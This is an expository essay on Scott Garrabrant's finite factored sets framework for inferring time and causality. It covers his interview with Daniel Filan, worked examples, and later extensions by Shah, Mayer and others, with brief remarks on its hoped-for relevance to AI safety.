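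More recent evidence supports the general idea. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Each token stood for one of 432 combinations of the processes' outputs, but nothing in the data revealed this. Tracking all five processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately would take 10 in total. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, compared with the 135 that a joint representation would have needed. Each process had its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Such subspaces need not line up with individual neurons.

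Their theory uses hidden Markov models rather than factored sets, and they use "orthogonal" in its ordinary geometric sense. Filan's distinction also still applies. Shai and colleagues knew what to look for because they had built the five processes into the data, but someone examining a network trained on ordinary text would not know in advance which processes to look for.

### Why it might matter for existential risk

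The route from this mathematics to safer AI is indirect. Garrabrant wants to be less confused about agency, particularly about agents embedded in their environment. People overseeing an AI system would like to look at it and work out what it is optimizing for, and knowing which concepts it uses would help. Garrabrant told Filan that he sometimes felt such work would not help and that he should do something else. At other times, he looked at more practical questions and found that they depended on what he was trying to understand.

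Garrabrant's example was myopia, a proposed safety property that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had written about. A myopic system optimizes locally and does not look far ahead. Garrabrant said that trying to work out what this means made him want a better notion of time and of the boundary between agent and environment. Filan suggested simply using physical time and requiring the system to care only about the next ten seconds. Garrabrant replied that nobody can look at a system and tell whether it is optimizing for the next ten seconds.

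This is a good reply, but the difficulty is with reading a system's goals and would remain even if everyone agreed about time. Garrabrant partly conceded this, saying that the thought about myopia he had been trying to recall was about counterfactuals and the agent's boundary rather than time. In the paper, he explains that some counterfactuals are unclear because a partition may not be detailed enough to specify the change. In the lawn example, "suppose it had rained" changes one factor, but "suppose the grass had been wet" doesn't specify whether to change the rain, the sprinkler or both.

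He also defended working so abstractly on more general grounds. While trying to understand time and decision theory, he had stumbled on something that might identify good concepts. He took this as a reason to think that abstract work can have far-reaching consequences, though one lucky find is weak evidence that others will follow.

### Data, coincidences and symmetry

Filan asked how someone could infer the factored set of their own life without getting lots of reruns. Garrabrant replied, as he would for Pearl's method, that inferring time makes most sense for a trial that one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times". To check whether a distribution fits the framework, one can treat every observed independence as an orthogonality and see whether the results contradict each other. He thought the uses in embedded agency avoided the need for repeated trials, since the modeller writes down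 a factored set instead of inferring one. Repetition may not be a problem for neural networks either, because a researcher can run the same network millions of times.

General position causes a different problem. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question may well assign it a probability of one half, following the principle of indifference. Such values create independences that do not come from orthogonality. Garrabrant said that neither his framework nor Pearl's "believes in" rational probabilities. Filan added that a computer can output only countably many numbers, so general position seems to exclude every probability a computer could assign.

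Both statements are too strong, because general position excludes only the solutions of particular equations. In the two-bit example, the probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 are rational and cause no trouble. Apart from 0 and 1, the only value to avoid for either factor is one half. But the excluded values include the ones that result from treating all possibilities as equally likely, and Garrabrant describes in the paper how this blocks one of his original hopes. Logical induction, a method he and others published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He would like to infer from those probabilities which logical facts come before others, but a uniform distribution over four possibilities is likely to keep appearing, at least approximately, and the framework cannot handle it.

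In the interview he proposed adding a group of symmetries to the factored set, a remedy he described as "formal but wrong". For example, if the set is all strings of five bits, with one factor per bit, a fitting distribution normally has five free probabilities. If the symmetries allow any two positions to be swapped, all five probabilities must be equal, so only one is free. If they also allow 0 and 1 to be swapped, every bit must be a fair coin, and the probability of one half follows from the structure rather than being a coincidence.

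Garrabrant warned that the fundamental theorem would not carry over, at least not in any simple way. For example, only one distribution now fits the fair coins, and in it the first bit is independent of whether the first two bits differ. These two variables are therefore independent in every fitting distribution, even though their histories overlap. A statistician could no longer infer orthogonality from independence, and Garrabrant did not know how inference would work without that step.

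### Infinite sets

Garrabrant gave Filan two examples of what goes wrong when the framework is extended to infinite sets. Both use the set of infinite strings of 0s and 1s, with one factor for each bit.

The first example concerns two questions: is the string all zeros, and is it all ones? If the bits are independent and bit n is 1 with probability pₙ, then

P(all zeros) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

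P(all ones) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ …

The first product can be positive only if pₙ approaches 0 as n grows, which makes the second product zero. So in every fitting distribution, at least one of the two strings has probability zero. An event with probability zero is independent of everything, so the two questions are always independent. Yet answering either one requires every bit, so they share their whole history and should not count as orthogonal. The problem doesn't arise with five fair coins. Each string then has probability 1/32 and the two cannot occur together, so the questions are dependent.

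Filan wondered whether a condition like measurability, the usual way of excluding badly behaved sets in probability theory, would help. Garrabrant said it would not be enough. His definition also requires choosing which bits to use before seeing any of them, so it does not allow a person reading the string to stop at the first 1 and answer "no" to the first question.

In the second example, the definition of history itself fails. The question is whether the string contains finitely many ones. The answer does not depend on the first bit, or even on the first million. A set of bits is enough to answer the question exactly when it leaves out only finitely many of them, so any sufficient set can be made smaller and there is no smallest one. The chimera argument does not extend to infinitely many sets. No bit belongs to every sufficient set, so their intersection is empty.

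One could define the history as that intersection. The question would then have an empty history, like a constant, and would be orthogonal to itself. This fits Kolmogorov's zero–one law, which implies that the answer is "yes" with probability 0 or 1 whenever the bits are independent. But Garrabrant disliked the definition because many other properties would fail. In the paper, he prefers to merge the infinitely many factors into finitely many larger ones and test orthogonality there. He also conjectures that the fundamental theorem holds when there are finitely many factors, even if each has infinitely many values.

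### Too many variables to draw

Filan also wanted pictures like those in Pearl's theory and relativity. Garrabrant thought their absence had to do with variable non-realism. Ten yes-or-no variables make a graph of ten nodes, but they distinguish 1,024 possible worlds, and every partition of those worlds is as much a variable as the original ten. The number of partitions has nearly 2,000 digits. Drawing the factored set would not help, because it would be a row of unconnected nodes.

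If nobody chooses the variables in advance, there are too many candidates for any computer to examine, even in this small case, so any practical method would need some other way to narrow them down.

### The work he hoped others would do

Garrabrant expected to spend his own time on applications and told Filan he did not see many ways to change the basic definitions. He listed four extensions he would like to see.

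The first was a version in category theory, the branch of mathematics that describes objects through the maps between them. He had worked out much of it but kept changing it, and he liked that the existing version required almost no background. The category theory version might also make conditional orthogonality look more natural. To condition on an event, one would merge as few factors as needed for the event to restrict each remaining factor separately. For example, the event that two coins match restricts them jointly, so they merge into one factor with four values. Both coins depend on that factor, so they are not orthogonal. This partly motivates the mixing requirement that he had left unexplained in the talk.

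He also wanted someone to work out the infinite case and apply it to physics, where he thought there was a real chance of good applications. Arrows in a causal graph run from direct causes to their effects, but in continuous time there is always another moment between any two, so no cause is direct. In a factored set, "before" is more like being an ancestor than a parent, and one can always add detail between two variables.

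For a third project, Garrabrant thought a program could search for more proofs of temporal inference, since he had proved only a couple of examples by hand. In the paper, he adds that nobody knew whether the problem was decidable, meaning whether some procedure always determines if a list of orthogonalities implies that X is before Y. A program can refute such a claim by finding a model where it fails, but it can't confirm the claim by checking models, because there are infinitely many and no known limit on how large a model it needs to check. It can confirm the claim by finding a proof, but failing to find one doesn't refute it. If a claim held in every model but had no proof of the kind the program looks for, both searches would run forever.

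The paper also raises the possibility of inferring time without any independences. A model with n two-valued factors has only n free probabilities, while a distribution over k outcomes has k − 1. If k − 1 is larger than n, the model can produce only some distributions, and which ones it can produce might reveal something about its structure. This would not determine the order of the days in cousin_it's example of owning a car on Monday and Tuesday. The natural model has three factors: whether someone has a car on Monday, whether a person without one buys one, and whether an owner gives theirs up. A distribution over the four outcomes also has three free probabilities, so the model can produce any distribution, and so can the same model with the days reversed.

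The last item on his list was symmetric factored sets, which he thought he was most likely to work on himself because they might help with embedded agency. The paper's closing section on future work covers the infinite case, physics and computation, but not symmetries or a version in category theory. He warned that it would probably include some dead ends.

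## Late 2021 to 2026: how the framework was extended and used

In September 2021 Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained finite factored sets in his Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that deep learning finds useful features by itself, but existing models of causal inference need someone to supply the features first. Garrabrant's framework can compare different sets of features. Shah's example is a menu of chai, Sprite, lava cake, strawberry sorbet, lasagna and caesar salad. Type of food and temperature form one factorization of the menu, and first letter and number of words form another. Someone who wants to know which items need a glass would choose type and temperature.

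Shah acknowledged that nobody had yet applied the theory to learned features or embedded agency, the problems that motivated it, though there were a few examples of inference. He also pointed out that the factors of a factored set together determine everything in the situation, while the features in a real neural network capture only part of it.

### From graphs to factored sets

Shah also showed how to translate a causal graph. Suppose rain makes a sidewalk wet, but not reliably. The graph has two nodes, and they are dependent, so they cannot both be factors. Shah uses three factors instead: whether it rained, whether the sidewalk gets wet if it rains, and whether it gets wet if it doesn't. Each has two answers, which makes eight points. If the chances of "yes" are 30%, 90% and 10%, the points have these probabilities:

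| Rain? | Wet if it rains? | Wet if it doesn't? | Sidewalk | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | wet | 0.027 |
| yes | yes | no | wet | 0.243 |
| yes | no | yes | dry | 0.003 |
| yes | no | no | dry | 0.027 |
| no | yes | yes | wet | 0.063 |
| no | yes | no | dry | 0.567 |
| no | no | yes | wet | 0.007 |
| no | no | no | dry | 0.063 |

The history of rain is the rain factor, and the history of the sidewalk is all three factors, so rain comes first. Thomas Kehrenberg worked through a similar translation in *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* (2022). In general, each node gets one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take, so a node with ten two-valued causes needs 1,024 factors.

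This translation preserves the whole graph. Suppose a wet sidewalk sometimes makes people slip. Once we know the sidewalk is wet, slipping depends only on the factor "slips if wet", while the history of rain contains the rain factor and both sidewalk factors. The histories do not overlap, so the sidewalk screens off slipping from rain, as d-separation implies. For graphs translated this way, two nodes are structurally independent exactly when they are d-separated, and one comes before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from it to the other. These two relations are enough to reconstruct the graph, because d-separation determines which nodes have an arrow between them and the order determines which way each arrow points.

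The translation adds an assumption that no data could test, which is that the two sidewalk factors are independent. On any given day, we can see what the sidewalk does in the weather that occurs, but not what it would have done in different weather, so we never see both factors at once.

### What replaces "do"

In March 2022 Chris van Merwijk asked on LessWrong, the forum where Garrabrant had posted his talk, what the equivalent of Pearl's "do" operator was for factored sets. The operator represents forcing a variable to take a value. Seeing that the sidewalk is wet raises the chance of rain from 30% to about 79%, but wetting it with a hose leaves the chance at 30%.

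Garrabrant had given Filan part of an answer in 2021. He said that one can view a factored set as a theory of intervention, because its elements are like lists of values and one can imagine changing one value but not the others. The hose works this way, setting both sidewalk factors to "yes" and leaving the rain factor alone. But someone has to know which factors belong to the sidewalk, and that information comes from the graph. If rain and a sprinkler fully determine whether the grass is wet, the grass has no factors of its own to change.

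A more serious objection is that two descriptions of a world can give the same factored set but different results under intervention. In one, X is 1 and Y copies X. In the other, X is 1 and Y is 1. Forcing X to be 0 makes Y 0 in the first case and leaves it at 1 in the second. Without that intervention, the only possible outcome in either case is X = 1 and Y = 1, so both descriptions give the factored set with one element and no factors. A factored set contains only worlds that can occur, so it omits the worlds the do operator applies to, which the causal rules never produce.

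If X is sometimes 0, the two cases have different possible outcomes. When Y copies X, the outcomes are 00 and 11, and the history of Y contains X. When Y is always 1, the outcomes are 01 and 11, and the history of Y is empty. A modeller can therefore avoid the problem by including the outcome where X is 0, but must already know what Y would do in it. Garrabrant returned to counterfactuals in a November 2022 post called *Counterfactability*. But the objection still applies to the framework on its own, because no definition that uses only the factored set can distinguish two cases with the same factored set.

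### Means and other exact functions

Matthias Mayer rewrote the framework for a bachelor's thesis, which he presented in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* (2023). He replaced partitions and factorizations with functions and products. He also proved that inference in the framework is decidable, which Garrabrant had left open in 2021, though the procedure may take far too long to be useful. In a comment on LessWrong, Mayer said he would probably work on efficient inference next.

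A fuller restatement of the framework appeared in December 2024 under the name "factored space models". It uses the ordinary language of random variables and calls orthogonality "structural independence". Its main argument against causal graphs generalizes Garrabrant's complaint about coarse variables.

Suppose the temperatures of three rooms vary independently, and a heating bill depends on their mean and on chance. The variables are the three temperatures, the mean and the bill. Once we know the mean, we learn nothing more about the bill from the individual temperatures. We also learn nothing more about it from the mean if we already know all three temperatures, because we can calculate the mean from them.

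Inferring a graph from data requires that every d-separation in the graph be an independence in the data (the Markov condition) and that every independence in the data be a d-separation in the graph (faithfulness). If an arrow joins two variables, no choice of other variables d-separates them. The bill is independent of each temperature given the mean, and of the mean given the temperatures, so no arrow can join it to any of them. With no arrows, the bill would be independent of everything, which it is not, so no graph satisfies both conditions.

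A factored space needs four factors here, one for each room and one for the chance element in the bill. Given the mean, the history of the bill contains only the chance element, and the history of the temperatures contains only the room factors. Given the temperatures, the history of the mean is empty. Both independences therefore follow from the structure. But the mean and the full list of temperatures have the same history, so neither comes strictly before the other. Garrabrant had wanted to put the coarse description first in the Go example, and this model allows that order but doesn't require it.

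The example is a problem only for inferring graphs. Anyone who knows that the mean is a mean can draw arrows from the rooms to the mean and from the mean to the bill. That graph satisfies the Markov condition and misses only one independence. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) also mentions an older rule, D-separation with a capital D, for graphs in which some nodes are marked as exact functions of others. That rule handles the heating bill, but it doesn't take into account which function is involved, and Garrabrant's two-bit argument depends on the function. In his argument, the first bit can be determined from the second bit and whether the two bits differ, which would not be true of most functions.

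Each layer of a neural network is usually a deterministic function of the layer before it. Interpretability is therefore an obvious use for factored space models, but the 2024 work did not develop it.

### Infinitely many values, then infinitely many factors

Others soon began working on the infinite case. The LessWrong user Diffractor posted *Countably Factored Spaces* in September 2021, and Mayer worked on the problem throughout the autumn of 2023. That November he proved the fundamental theorem for finitely many factors, each with any number of values, as long as one ignores events of probability zero. Garrabrant had conjectured a similar result. Mayer's 2025 paper, a version of which was his master's thesis at the University of Bonn, extends the theorem to any number of factors.

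In the finite theory, a variable has a separate history for each value of the variable Z being conditioned on. The history of Bob's number, for example, depended on which envelope was chosen by the coin flip. When Z is continuous, each value has probability zero, so ordinary conditioning on it is undefined. Mayer therefore defines a single history, a set of factors that varies with the outcome, and treats two histories as equal if they differ only with probability zero.

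The mixing requirement from 2021, that recombining two elements of an event never leads outside it, also has to change. Mayer found a two-factor example that meets the requirement without giving independence. Each factor ranges over two copies of the interval from 0 to 1. Z sorts most of the points into groups of four that form the corners of a rectangle, so recombining two points in a group always gives a point in the same group. But Z also stretches the space unevenly. With one choice of settings, the four corners have weights in the ratio 16 : 16 : 16 : 15. Given the group, each factor then has a probability of 32/63 of lying in its first copy. The probability that both do is 16/63, or about 0.254, whereas independence would require about 0.258.

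Mayer's replacement test is whether the factors in the set are independent of the remaining factors given Z. Checking this under one distribution is enough. However, the definition of history now involves probability, which Garrabrant had avoided. Mayer hopes to recover a test that depends only on which events have probability zero.

The old proof by factoring polynomials does not work here either. Mayer's proof instead changes the distribution of one factor at a time. Let P and Q be two distributions that differ only in that factor, and let R be their average, in which the factors are still independent. Suppose events A and B are independent under all three. Writing out the condition for R and cancelling leaves

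(P(A) − Q(A)) · (P(B) − Q(B)) = 0

A single change to one factor can therefore alter the probability of A or of B, but not both. The version that conditions on Z has the same form. Mayer also shows that if some change to a factor alters the probability of A, then changes that do so lie arbitrarily close to every other change to that factor. No factor can affect both probabilities, because if one change altered A's and another altered B's, some change would alter both, which would contradict the equation.

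The two-bit example illustrates the equation. The factors are the first bit, which is 1 with probability 0.3, and whether the bits differ. If the probability that the bits differ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability that the second bit is 1 rises from 0.38 to 0.46. Therefore, in at least one fitting distribution, the second bit is not independent of whether the bits differ.

### The two counterexamples of 2021

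Garrabrant had given Filan two examples of infinite strings of bits on which the framework fails. Mayer's theory handles both by fixing a reference distribution in advance and considering only distributions that give probability zero to the same events as the reference does.

One example used two events, that a string is all zeros and that it is all ones, at least one of which always has probability zero. In Mayer's theory, an event of probability zero counts as a constant and has an empty history, so the two events are structurally independent, in agreement with the theorem. But the history of "all zeros" now depends on the reference distribution. If the all-zero string has positive probability, the history contains every bit that can vary. Otherwise it is empty.

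The other example was the question of whether a string contains finitely many ones, which has no smallest sufficient set of bits. The zero–one law makes the answer certain under any reference distribution, so the question's history is empty. Mayer defines the history as the intersection of all sufficient sets, the definition Garrabrant had disliked. The properties Garrabrant expected to lose still hold if one ignores events of probability zero. For example, the history of two variables taken together is the union of their histories.

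However, "every distribution" now has a narrower meaning. Suppose the reference distribution makes every bit a fair coin. A distribution in which every bit is 1 with probability 0.6 gives strings with 60% ones in the long run. The set of such strings has probability zero under the reference distribution, so the theorem does not cover this distribution. The probabilities may differ from one half in infinitely many places only if the differences shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum. Mayer cannot drop the restriction, because the two-factor example shows that no single history of this kind is right for all distributions at once.

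The theory still does not cover processes in continuous time, which interested Garrabrant because of physics. Mayer expects it to cover processes that move in discrete steps, each depending on the one before. In continuous time, changing the probabilities between two moments generally destroys that kind of dependence, and he does not know how to proceed.

### Inferring an arrow

Mayer also used the theory to infer the direction of a cause in what he calls a toy setting. Let V₁ be what someone spends in a month and V₂ what is left of their pay. If they have no savings or debts, their pay is V₁ + V₂. Suppose spending is independent of pay in the data, and not through a numerical coincidence. Garrabrant's two-bit argument, with addition in place of "the bits differ", then implies that spending comes before what is left. Mayer proves this result for any operation that forms a group, which is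 roughly an operation one can always undo.

Mayer gets from this order to an arrow by using Pearl's structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise. If every variable actually depends on its own noise, there must be a path of arrows from V₁ to V₂. Without that condition, there may be no such path. Suppose the person sets a random budget that nobody records and spends exactly that amount. The data look the same, but the budget causes both V₁ and V₂, and no path leads from one to the other. Garrabrant would reply that the budget and the spending are the same variable. Mayer's condition excludes this case, but it also excludes every variable that is an exact function of its causes, including the mean temperature. Mayer can therefore derive the arrow only where the problem that prompted the framework doesn't arise.

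Structural causal models resolve the objection about copying because they store the functions, and "Y copies X" is a different function from "Y is 1". But histories depend only on the noise and the resulting values, so the histories are the same in both cases.

Coincidences are also a problem here because they can arise under one of the most common assumptions in statistics, that variables follow bell curves. If pay and spending are independent and their bell curves have equal width, V₁ + V₂/2 is independent of V₂, and the same kind of argument puts V₂ before V₁. Such distributions, like fair coins, are not in general position. Mayer is confident that structural independence will lead to methods of causal discovery, as d-separation did, but the toy example is his only demonstration.

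### Uptake

Most LessWrong posts about the framework came early. The site's *Finite Factored Sets* topic page lists 29 posts, 15 from 2021 and only two from 2025. One of the 2025 posts is Mayer's announcement of his general theory. Magdalena Wache's introduction of December 2022 has overtaken Garrabrant's own talk as the post with the most votes, and it supplies the pictures that Filan had felt were missing.

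In January 2023 David Reber asked there about using factored sets for causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to recover causal variables from raw data such as images. This is close to the use Shah put first in 2021. The question received three comments.
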